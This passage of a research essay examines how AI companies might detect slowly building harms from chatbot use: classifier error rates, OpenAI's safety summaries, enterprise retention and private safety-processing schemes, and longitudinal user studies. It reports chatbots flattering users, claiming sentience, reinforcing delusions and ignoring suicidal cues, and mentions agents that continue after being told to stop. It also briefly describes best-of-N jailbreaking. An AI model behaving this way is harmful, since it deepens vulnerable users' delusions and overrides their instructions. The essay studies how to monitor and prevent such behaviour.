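Outsiders have nevertheless used these numbers because little else is available. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that chatbots had about 243 million weekly users in the United States by December 2025. It applies a 0.15% weekly share from OpenAI to all of them, which gives roughly 365,000 people. This assumes that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT users. The paper acknowledges that the estimate depends more on this assumption as OpenAI's market share shrinks.

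A study of hospital records gives only weak support to OpenAI's estimate. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, and they write that this converges with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%. But their figure is about a fifth of OpenAI's, and it covers more than three years and only patients whose clinicians happened to write about a chatbot. OpenAI counted symptoms among all kinds of users in one week, whether or not the chatbot had made anything worse.

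### One real case in twenty flags

Suppose a company wants to find the 0.07% of its users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and its classifier catches 76% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The 76% is the recall of Microsoft's two-stage system, but both rates are assumptions, because Microsoft measured something different and nobody has published such figures for a system that looks for users in distress. Among a million users, 700 are real cases, and the classifier catches 532 of them. It also flags 9,993 other people, so about 5% of the flagged users are real cases.

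A second stage can greatly improve this. The last two rows below show the results if that stage is a stronger model that keeps 90% of the real cases and lets through either 2% or 20% of the false alarms.

| Group, per million users | Real cases | Others | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 700 | 999,300 | 0.07% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 532 | 9,993 | 5% |
| Still flagged, if 2% of false alarms get through | 479 | 200 | 71% |
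| Still flagged, if 20% get through | 479 | 1,999 | 19% |

The choice between the last two rows depends on whether both stages make the same mistakes. The second stage corrects most of the first stage's errors if they are roughly random. But if the first stage wrongly flags crime novels and the stronger model does too, many of the false alarms remain.

With 800 million weekly users, the classifier alone would flag about 8.4 million people a week. If a reviewer took five minutes per case, the company would need about 17,500 full-time reviewers, and 19 of every 20 people whose chats they read would have been flagged by mistake. With the better second stage, about 1,100 reviewers would be enough. Triage therefore saves money and protects privacy, because reviewers read one fewer private conversation for each false alarm the software removes.

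The precision of 0.86 in the Microsoft study does not carry over to real users. The team chose a test sample with many positive examples, and precision falls as real cases become rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. False alarms also add up over many replies. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of replies, a healthy user who gets 20 replies a week has a 4% chance of a false flag each week. To keep that chance at 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one reply in 2,000.

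A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high for OpenAI's system. At that rate it would have flagged more than 1% of users, about 15 times the published 0.07%, so either the system makes far fewer false alarms or OpenAI corrected for them. Even if the system wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 5,000, those users would make up more than a quarter of the 0.07% unless OpenAI corrected for the error.

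### What the definitions leave out

The eight behaviors in the Microsoft study do not include flattery. A chatbot that calls a user's theory of faster-than-light travel a historic breakthrough passes, as long as it doesn't also claim to be conscious or promise to agree with the user forever. Such praise was common in the logs of Moore and colleagues. The replies to the man who distrusts his brother would also pass, because offering a plausible reading of a quarrel is not one of the behaviors in the table.

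OpenAI developed a set of classifiers for flattery with researchers at MIT and released it publicly in 2025. Steven Adler, who formerly led product safety at OpenAI, ran them on the transcript of Allan Brooks, a user whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. These figures come from a single case that was already known. To judge whether the classifiers could have picked Brooks out of millions of users, one would also need to know how often they flag ChatGPT's messages in ordinary chats, such as those about planning a wedding.

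Some harms leave few traces in any single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot, all of which can develop without anyone writing anything overtly unsafe. Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviors that a single reply can reveal, partly because narrow definitions are easier to label reliably.

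A detector that ignores role-play misses much of what happens on a companion app, but one that takes it literally can flag a large share of replies. The Microsoft team left role-play out of the training data, then tested the system on 7,637 replies from Replika. The stronger model, used alone, flagged 26.7% of them for claiming a physical body, mostly because of stage directions, while the trained classifiers flagged far fewer. Akpinar and colleagues could not say which was right. The answer may depend on the user, since one person may type out a hug as a game and another may believe that somebody is there.

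Even trained people find these judgments hard. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), three people labeled whether messages endorsed a delusion, with the three preceding messages as context. Their agreement was 0.60 for the chatbot's messages and 0.53 for users' messages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Against their majority label, a language model had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.82 on the chatbot's messages, and 0.67 and 0.80 on users' messages. The lower precision on users' messages modestly supports Microsoft's decision to score replies.

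### Checking a classifier without reading chats

A company can measure precision by reading the chats its system flags, but measuring recall is much harder because the missed cases are in chats nobody has read. Bergson and colleagues had the same difficulty at Vanderbilt. They read only notes that contained AI-related keywords, so their count could not include a patient whose psychiatrist never mentioned a chatbot.

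In the example above, the classifier misses 168 of the 700 real cases. Those 168 are among about 989,000 unflagged users, or roughly one in 5,900. To find ten of them by random sampling, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 59,000 people, nearly all of them healthy. Ten cases would still give only a rough estimate of recall.

Reviewers could focus on chats that scored just below the threshold for flagging, where missed harms are most likely. This would considerably reduce the reading, but it would not find the most worrying misses, in which a new kind of harm gets an ordinary score.

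Akpinar and colleagues suggest that companies avoid routinely reading users' chats by testing classifiers before launch on synthetic conversations and on real ones from outside sources, such as logs that users have donated. In their own tests, a human reviewer agreed with 96.6% of the two-stage system's flags on 177 chatbot replies from the public part of the donated logs. On the Replika excerpts, which people had posted on Reddit, precision was about 76%, with a wide margin of error. Reviewers looked only at flagged replies in both cases, so the recall of 0.76 comes only from the synthetic test.

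That makes the synthetic data very important, but it has two weaknesses. Its scenarios last at most six turns, while the donated logs contain far longer sessions. GPT-5.4.2 also supplied most of the training labels and serves as the second stage, so both stages are likely to miss any kind of reply it fails to recognize. The main protection against this is the single human annotator who checked a sample of the labels.

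Donated chats are real conversations, but people who are still convinced by their chatbot have no reason to donate them. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals. Its founder acknowledges selection bias in the accounts, and men are overrepresented. Donated chats also become outdated quickly. Moore and colleagues found that 81% of the chats they collected were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, although they could not identify the model for nine of the 19 participants. A classifier that recognizes GPT-4o's style of flattery may do worse with a newer chatbot that flatters more subtly.

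Akpinar and colleagues warn that a classifier's probabilities may not be accurate in live use, and they call for human evaluation on representative conversations. OpenAI already has contractors reading ordinary chats for Project Lily. If 300 of them each read 40 sessions a day, they could read a week of chats from 59,000 people, at six sessions per person, in about six weeks. OpenAI would first have to group each person's sessions under a temporary code and ask the contractors to assess the user as well as grade the reply.

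## Linking a user's sessions without letting staff read them

Reviewers who assess a user across conversations have to read a lot of private text. Software can do part of the linking instead, carrying a warning from one session to a later one without staff opening either. OpenAI does this for the public through safety summaries in ChatGPT. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also built similar systems for businesses, after a dispute over how long an AI company may keep its customers' data.

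### Notes that carry a warning into the next chat

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he wants his former business partner to suffer. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks what time a certain office building empties in the evening. The question is worrying only in light of Monday's conversation.

OpenAI introduced its safety summaries, short notes that a specially trained model writes, for such cases. If the later chat raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use the note to respond more carefully, for example by calming the conversation, withholding a harmful detail or steering the man toward help. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a note, how much earlier context matters and how long the model should keep considering it. The notes expire, but OpenAI does not say in its announcement how long they last.

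Only ChatGPT needs to read the summary in this process, which protects the man's privacy from OpenAI's staff but also means that the summary by itself alerts nobody. It affects only what ChatGPT writes next.

### What OpenAI's tests can show

OpenAI tested the change on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs appeared in an earlier conversation, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the gains were 50% and 16%, respectively.

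These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If "39%" is a relative gain, a model that used to respond safely in 30% of the suicide and self-harm cases now does so in about 42%, while one that started at 70% now does so in 97%. Since no model can exceed 100%, ChatGPT must have fallen short before the update in at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, and in at least 34% of the cases of harm to others. OpenAI chose hard cases, so everyday failure rates were presumably much lower.

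OpenAI also graded the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality score deserves more attention, because the chatbot will treat the summary as fact in a later chat. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. A summary that records a crime novelist's plot as her own intention is worse than no summary, and she may never learn why ChatGPT has become guarded with her.

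People who compared ordinary replies with and without the summaries had no meaningful preference, so the feature doesn't seem to worsen everyday use. The tests don't establish how often the model fails to write a note when it should. They also can't show whether the feature reduced harm to any user, since the conversations were made up for the test.

OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as future extensions, which would still leave out delusion and dependence. A gradual harm would also need a different kind of note. A note such as "The user wrote that he wants to die" records one event in one session. The man from the earlier example, who is losing trust in his family, never writes a sentence like that. A useful note about him would have to describe a change over ten weeks, such as that he used to mention his brother's side of a quarrel and no longer does. An expiry date that suits an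 acute crisis might delete the earlier observations needed for that comparison.

Writing such a note without overstepping would be difficult. The statement "the user believes that his brother is lying to him" may be accurate, and the belief may be entirely reasonable, since the brother may in fact be lying. The most useful facts for identifying dependence might be the hours and dates of use, which a conversation summary doesn't capture unless software adds them.

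### The dispute over business data

Businesses often use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. By default, OpenAI logs API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It approves some customers for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs. A bank or hospital may need this to meet its confidentiality obligations. Classifiers still check each request, but the content is not kept, so it cannot be compared with later requests.

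Anthropic was the first to limit this arrangement. On 9 June 2026 it began requiring businesses that use its most capable models to let it keep prompts and responses for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the requirement by citing attacks that only show up across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and data extortion may also look like routine work until someone sees the requests together. The change did not affect consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

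Under this rule, Anthropic stores the text, except that Amazon or Google stores it for customers who buy Claude through them. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys. Anthropic's staff cannot read the text by default, but if an automated system flags it, a small set of approved reviewers may read the actual conversation to investigate. A log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety flag or a legal duty requires keeping it longer.

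OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks appear only across several interactions, and offered to look for them without holding readable text. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems examine related interactions and return a safety signal giving the category and severity of the suspected activity. OpenAI can act on the signal, for example by enforcing its rules, but its staff still do not see the text. The customer investigates and may share material with OpenAI to appeal a decision or explain legitimate work.

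Some exchanges are still stored under zero data retention. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of OpenAI's implementation guide, when a classifier refers an exchange for closer checking or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage. They stay there for 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock the record.

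OpenAI can still retain content in some cases. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review regardless of the customer's settings. It can also withdraw zero data retention for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. Under one option, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content on its servers in encrypted logs that people may not review unless the law requires it. Under another, Safety Retention, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

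Anthropic changed course in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies and several cloud providers. Customers can store their activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic and send flags straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the traffic. Each of these protections is optional, and Anthropic doesn't charge for them, although the cloud provider bills for storage. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement what it learns when a customer receives a flag.

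Both systems have begun to reach customers. According to Convective, OpenAI's phased rollout began on 22 September, and by late November OpenAI's developer documentation listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option. The same documentation refers readers to Appendix A of the technical white paper that OpenAI promised for September, so that paper exists. The status of Anthropic's rollout is less clear. Its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased release aimed at broad availability in the fall. In late November, according to *Covered Models*, Anthropic was still offering eligible businesses zero data retention for internal use of its Fable models until the new system is ready for them.

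That temporary offer is a little awkward for Anthropic's argument, because if detecting the worst attacks requires 30 days of data, Anthropic has given up that ability for some customers while it finishes building a replacement. It presumably judged that these businesses were low risk, or that losing them would cost too much. Either way, customers with enough bargaining power could negotiate the retention rule, while people who confide in a chatbot have no group to negotiate for them. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large US banks spent months on the design, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The group's president said they had settled, among other things, "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

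### Which harms and which users each system covers

| System | How far back it looks | Harms it looks for | Whom it covers | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety summaries | A limited period; length unpublished | Suicide, self-harm, harm to others | ChatGPT users | Nobody; the chatbot adjusts its replies |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | 30 days, longer for flagged content | Misuse such as jailbreaking, espionage and extortion | Businesses on its most capable models that previously had zero data retention | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
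| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Records last 30 days | Misuse across related requests; AI agents that exceed their instructions | Eligible business and API customers | The customer |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A rolling window; length unpublished | Attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons; stolen credentials | Eligible businesses on its most capable models | The customer |

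The business systems mainly detect people who misuse a model, but in a cumulative harm the user is usually the one who suffers, and may be following every rule. These systems also do not cover the people most likely to be affected. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Private Safety Processing excludes ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans.

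Thirty days is also better suited to detecting attackers than slow harms. A burst of jailbreak attempts may be over within an hour, but the man's 60 mildly worrying sessions were spread over ten weeks.

Still, parts of the design would transfer. OpenAI wants Private Safety Processing to catch cases where an AI agent keeps going after the user tells it to stop, so the system already monitors the model's behavior as well as the customer's. A category for chatbots that plead with users not to leave would fit alongside such cases. Akpinar and colleagues have already defined these behaviors precisely enough for a classifier to score them.

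Deciding who should receive the signal is harder. At a bank, a flag goes to a security team whose job is to protect the bank. If a startup runs a companion app on OpenAI's API, OpenAI's customer is the startup, so a flag about a user's growing attachment would go to a company that may earn more as that attachment grows. With ChatGPT, the customer is the user. Sending him the flag would be transparent, but a user who suspects that people are watching him would then learn that software has been monitoring his conversations.

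### Harms that have no category yet

A signal made of a category and a severity can only flag harms that someone has already listed. In March 2025, ChatGPT users began writing to OpenAI's leaders about cosmic revelations. OpenAI's investigators were then using categories such as fraud, so a system limited to those categories would have produced no signal from an excited conversation about a new theory of physics. Even if it had kept conversations perfectly private, it would have worked as intended while the harm spread.

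Software can measure how much a conversation differs from most others, but adding an "unusual" category would help little because it would also include novelists, speakers of rare languages and people with eccentric hobbies. Suppose the system marks 1% of users as unusual every month, and one month the share rises to 1.05%. The company would know that something had changed among one user in 2,000, but someone would have to read a few of the conversations to find out what, which the design rules out.

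The 2025 emails were a poor sample because they came only from people confident enough to write to a chief executive. But a reader could learn from a single email what the harm was like, which no number of severity scores would have shown.

Private linking works much better once someone has described a new harm. The company can then write a definition and run it over whatever text its software can still process. If the customer's storage holds 30 days of records, the software could check the past month on the first day, but only the exchanges that a classifier had referred or the sampling rule had picked, which may be few. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI keeps until the user deletes them, the software could go back years. Staff would see how many users matched and when the matches began without reading the conversations.

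Staff who can't read the text are also slow to discover a system's mistakes. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns whether a flag was right only if a customer volunteers an explanation, and customers with a grievance are the most likely to do so. Suppose the system raises 1,000 flags, of which 700 are correct. If half of the wrongly flagged customers complain and 5% of the correctly flagged ones share anything, OpenAI learns of 150 false flags and 35 correct ones. Precision in that sample would be 19%, although the true figure is 70%, and OpenAI might loosen a classifier that was working well.

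CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who says Anthropic's retention rule reflects a wish to keep enough content to investigate a case, while under OpenAI's system the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. He adds that no system can detect behavior over time without storing some information. He sees verification as the difficult part, since security firms have worked with derived signals for a generation.

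### Letting somebody look, with permission or a record

The obvious solution is for a company to ask users, while they are well, whether trained reviewers may read their linked sessions if software detects an unusual change. Business customers can already choose to share material, but they do so only after something has been flagged, and new kinds of harm aren't flagged. Permission given in advance would avoid this problem.

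Suppose a new harm affects one user in 10,000, and reviewers need to see three cases to recognize a pattern. A group of 50,000 volunteers would include five cases on average, with an 88% chance of at least three. If people in trouble volunteer half as often as others, the average falls to 2.5 and the chance to 46%. A service the size of ChatGPT could recruit far more than 50,000 people, so it would probably get enough volunteers even if many users were reluctant. Reviewers would still have to find the few cases among all the volunteers.

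They could not read every volunteer's history, so software would have to rank the volunteers by how much their conversations had changed. It would use several broad measures, such as length, time of day and range of subjects, so that the ranking did not depend on a harm already on the list. In the earlier example, about one in 21 people flagged by linked scores was on a harmful course. A ranking for an unknown harm would probably do worse, but if it did as well, 100 flagged histories of 60 sessions each would contain about five cases. At 40 sessions a day, one person could read them in 150 working days, or ten people in three weeks. That is a modest project for a company that already pays hundreds of contractors to grade replies.

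The alternative is to allow access to conversations without each user's consent, under strict supervision. Anthropic's June rule includes some of this supervision. It approves few readers and records every access in a log they cannot suppress. But Anthropic also employs the reviewers and sets their task, so even a good log cannot show whether they looked for the right thing.

Outsiders could help review linked sessions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a program in November 2026 under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The program includes a secure environment at OpenAI, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules on publication. These organizations specialize in testing AI models, so a version for cumulative harm would need clinicians. They would read linked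 histories labeled with temporary codes and could take away descriptions of patterns but not transcripts. OpenAI has not announced such a version, and its users might object to outsiders reading their conversations almost as much as to staff doing so.

Technical guarantees can reduce what people have to take on trust. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds infrastructure for these guarantees, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can strengthen safety checks without making human access routine. One tool is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Another is remote attestation, in which the hardware computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the program it is running. An outsider compares this with the fingerprint of a version that auditors have examined. If they match, the outsider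 knows that the approved program, unaltered, is handling the data.

A customer could thus confirm that the safety software returns only a category and a severity. But every update changes the software's fingerprint, so the assurance lapses unless auditors examine the new version. Tetali lists updates, appeals and incident handling among the open problems. If a user contests a flag that no person can inspect, someone has to decide whether to believe the user or the software.

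### Hidden profiles and the surveillance objection

Convective notes that OpenAI's promise about "personnel" covers people but still lets automated systems process the content. That may be enough for a business worried about trade secrets, but a private person can reasonably want more, because a safety summary affects him even if no human ever reads it. The summary is a machine-written record of his worst moments, stored for a period he doesn't know and used to decide how a chatbot he trusts will treat him.

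In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that AI chats may be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have". If that is right, software that processes a user's whole account and assesses the user is more intrusive than a staff member who reads a small part of it, even though the staff member could tell others what they read.

Once software links every user's sessions and returns a category, adding another category is easy. Few people would oppose the first ones, which concern suicide and violence, but a government might later ask for one on political extremism or illegal abortion, and the company could no longer answer that it had no means of looking. A business that holds its own keys has some protection, because it could at least notice new software requesting its records and refuse, but ChatGPT's users hold no such keys.

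However, OpenAI already has the full text of most consumer conversations, so a short note that expires adds little to what a thief or a court could obtain. ChatGPT's memory is already a more detailed profile than such a note. It would be odd for a company to remember a user's favorite restaurants to please them but refuse, on privacy grounds, to remember that they talked about killing themselves.

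That reply works well for suicide, where the danger is grave and the note can be brief and short-lived. It is weaker for delusion and dependence, because detecting them takes months of observing many people who are merely lonely or enthusiastic. A wrong note would also call a healthy person's beliefs into question. Monitoring for these harms would have to be justified by consent and by letting users see what the company has recorded about them.

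Someone planning violence who could see these summaries would delete them or move to another chatbot, so OpenAI has a reason to keep them hidden. That reason hardly applies to a woman who is slowly giving up her friends for a companion app, because she has nothing to evade. A monthly page could show her that she now spends four evenings a week with the app, up from one in the spring. It would need no hidden profile and no reader except her, though she might dismiss it as easily as a warning about screen time.

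## Studies that follow the same users over time

A monthly page of that kind would compare the woman with her own past. In late 2024 OpenAI began making a similar comparison for thousands of people without anyone having to read their chats. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, tracked heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, for three months. They expected speech to encourage emotional use more than text does.

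### Tracking 6,000 heavy users

Each day, software picked out the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages. Anyone picked stayed in the study until it ended, even if they later used ChatGPT less. The team then kept only the people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, about 6,000 in all.

A language model labeled their conversations by answering up to 25 yes-or-no questions. It began with five broad questions, such as whether the conversation suggested loneliness or dependence. A yes led to narrower questions, such as whether the user preferred the chatbot to people or whether the chatbot called the user "honey". The software made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, including those of a comparison group of randomly chosen voice users. It attached the labels to an internal user ID, and the study stored none of the text. A running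 score would work in much the same way.

The team analyzed people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the heavy users. For each person and each question, they calculated the share of each day's conversations for which the answer was yes and fitted a straight line through the daily shares. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, but a small group of users had lines that sloped upward.

Tracking users also showed that the signs were spread unevenly among them. On most questions, the answer was yes for fewer than 1% of most heavy users' conversations, but for more than half of a few heavy users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not have seen this because they rated conversations individually.

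Some of the upward lines are probably due to chance. If a user's true share stays at 20% and they have two conversations on each of 14 days, random variation alone will typically tilt the fitted line by about 24 percentage points between the first day and the last. With five conversations on each of 60 days, the typical error falls to 8 points. The method therefore works best on the heaviest ChatGPT users, who may also be the most important to monitor.

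The study also lacks a baseline for each person. Phang and colleagues warn that users entered the study only after they had become heavy users, so the data miss the early weeks of a growing attachment. When a person's level rose, the team could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused the increase or something else had, such as a divorce that left the person lonelier.

A pop-up survey partially checked the labels. In mid-November 2024, 4,076 people answered questions such as whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. The team could match answers with labels for about 400 of them, and those who called ChatGPT a friend had more "yes" labels. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, but the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed many of the people it was meant to study.

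One of the narrower questions was whether the chatbot had claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues later found such claims, or hints of them, in 21.2% of the chatbot's messages in the logs of people with delusions. None of the 25 questions covered grandiose praise or false beliefs, and the study included only voice conversations. Still, OpenAI had a working way to follow individual users months before the puzzling emails of March 2025. It used this method to look for attachment and would have needed different questions to find delusions.

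### A trial that measured life outside the chat

A company that labels conversations also needs to know how its users are doing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 28-day ChatGPT experiment that OpenAI and MIT ran alongside the tracking. The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults and gave them accounts. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss a personal, impersonal or open topic each day.

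Participants regularly filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use. Questionnaires can reveal changes that the chats may leave out, such as a user no longer calling friends. Participants also explicitly consented to the researchers using their conversations, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the conversations to MIT.

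Heavy users had worse outcomes on all four measures, but the differences were small. Each standard deviation of extra use was associated with a dependence score about 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so heavy use could have caused the worse outcomes or resulted from them. Participants who had less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

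Among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with more dependence than open-ended conversation was. A system that searches chats for emotional language could miss this dependence, because someone may come to rely on a chatbot for everyday advice and decisions without saying anything emotional.

The trial was far too small and too short to study delusions. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If that is right, a group of 981 people, the number who finished the trial, would include fewer than one such person on average. To include 20, the researchers would have needed about 29,000 finishers and, with the same dropout rate, about 74,000 recruits. The average participant chatted for just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest for about 28. The people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged some 20,000 messages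 each.

Another problem is that 61% of participants did not finish, which could have biased the results in either direction. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, among other rules. A participant in a crisis might well miss three days, while one growing attached to the chatbot might never miss any.

### Nineteen donated histories

ChatGPT lets users download their chats, so they can give researchers a linked history of their conversations without the company's help. Moore and colleagues collected such logs from September 2025 to January 2026 through a survey, press referrals and the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details from the logs it passed on. Family members provided some of the logs. One user had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

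Eleven of the 19 logs are dated. They span 346 to 1,006 days, with a median of 583, and average about four sessions a week, not far from the six assumed for the man in the earlier example. Because collection ended in January 2026, at least half of the dated logs must begin before July 2024. They may therefore include months of ordinary use before anything went wrong, which would provide the personal baseline that the OpenAI tracking lacked. The other eight logs are less useful for establishing a baseline, and five of them contain only one conversation.

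One user's chat history begins with requests for career advice. Later the user began working through personal matters with the chatbot, and the conversations moved toward spirituality and romance. Soon afterwards the user was planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. A reviewer who read only an early chat would have seen someone thinking about a job, while one who read only a late chat could not have known whether the wedding plans were a game, a story or the result of a gradual decline.

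To measure such changes, five of the researchers read samples of all the logs they had and three logs in full, and the team drafted 53 codes for things a user or chatbot might write. After several rounds they kept 28. A language model then scored almost every message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but codes about self-harm and violence required 9.

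The software finds too many matches. In a check of 280 randomly chosen message-and-code pairs, it marked 49 as matches, while the majority of human reviewers marked 25, and 19 pairs were marked by both. If this holds more widely, the rates that Moore and colleagues report could be about double what they should be on average, although accuracy varies a great deal between codes. One donor supplied 31% of all the messages, so any rate pooled across the logs partly reflects that person's messages. For messages about suicide and violence, two researchers read every match and counted only those they confirmed.

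After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages. These are correlations, and users who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking.

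The study's main measurements stop at the end of each conversation, even though the logs cover months. Charting the 28 codes month by month in the 11 dated histories would be the natural next step. Even a rough estimate of how long a delusion takes to form would help a company decide how long to keep its scores.

### What happens when the history gets longer

*DelusionEval* used the logs to test whether a longer history changes a chatbot's behavior. The researchers cut 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs. After each user message, they gave a newer model the exact conversation so far and asked it to reply. Another model scored the reply for one of 16 behaviors. The next test went back to the original conversation, so every model received the same history.

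The researchers then added earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Flattery did not clearly change. Testing a chatbot only on short excerpts will therefore make it look safer than it is in long sessions.

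The test does not show what happens across sessions, because the extra messages came from a single conversation and the models had no memory feature. Memory may matter a good deal. When the team gave the old excerpts to GPT-4o, the model that had written most of the original replies, delusional content appeared in 50.3% of its answers, compared with 86.2% of the originals. Part of the gap arises because the researchers had selected bad conversations, so new replies would usually look better. But the original chatbot may also have had memories and instructions that the researchers did not replay. ChatGPT's export files mark some messages as hidden from the user, and Moore and colleagues left these out of their analysis.

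Privacy limited what the team could share. Software replaced names and other identifiers, and eight researchers then checked the excerpts by hand. They concluded that they could not reliably anonymize the longer histories, so they withheld them. Names are easy to replace, but a person's job, illness, town and former spouse, mentioned over hundreds of messages, can together identify them. Evidence that builds up over a long history is therefore the hardest to anonymize.

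Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) restricts even the short excerpts to non-commercial research and bans passing them on. Researchers may not try to identify anyone or combine the excerpts with other data in a way that could help to do so. The agreement also bans using the excerpts for surveillance, insurance or job screening. The fields listed for each excerpt do not include a donor code, so outside researchers apparently cannot link one person's excerpts. Akpinar and colleagues could use the collection to study how risky replies cluster within conversations, but probably not to follow a person over time.

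### Who gives consent, and when

Donors usually come forward only once they or their families recognize the harm, which may be months after someone could have helped. Moore and colleagues also dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Only four donors gave any personal details. The trial recruited people in advance but had too few of them for rare harms to appear.

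OpenAI's tracking avoided both problems because it needed no volunteers. Phang and colleagues say it followed OpenAI's policy on user data, and they describe explicit consent only for the trial. They also argue that companies should inform users and let them opt in before any experiment on emotional wellbeing. Asking for consent to experiments but not to tracking is reasonable, although a person might mind being secretly scored for loneliness as much as being given a friendlier voice in an experiment.

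Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers anonymized data on confirmed harms and on borderline cases, which would supply some of the missing comparison. OpenAI gave their project a gift and free use of its models, but the team still had to find its own chat log donors.

### From data to publication

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* announced the tracking study and the trial on 21 March 2025. Fang and colleagues name the holidays as a possible influence on loneliness, so the trial probably ran around the turn of the year.

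| Study | People | Data collected | Published | Estimated time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, tracking | About 6,000 | From late 2024, with a survey in mid-November | March 2025 | 4 months after the survey |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 finishers | Probably winter 2024–25 | March 2025 | Under 6 months from the start |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 | September 2025 to January 2026 | March 2026 | 6 months from the start, 2 from the end |
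| *DelusionEval* | 18 | The same logs | August 2026 | 11 months from the start, 7 from the end |

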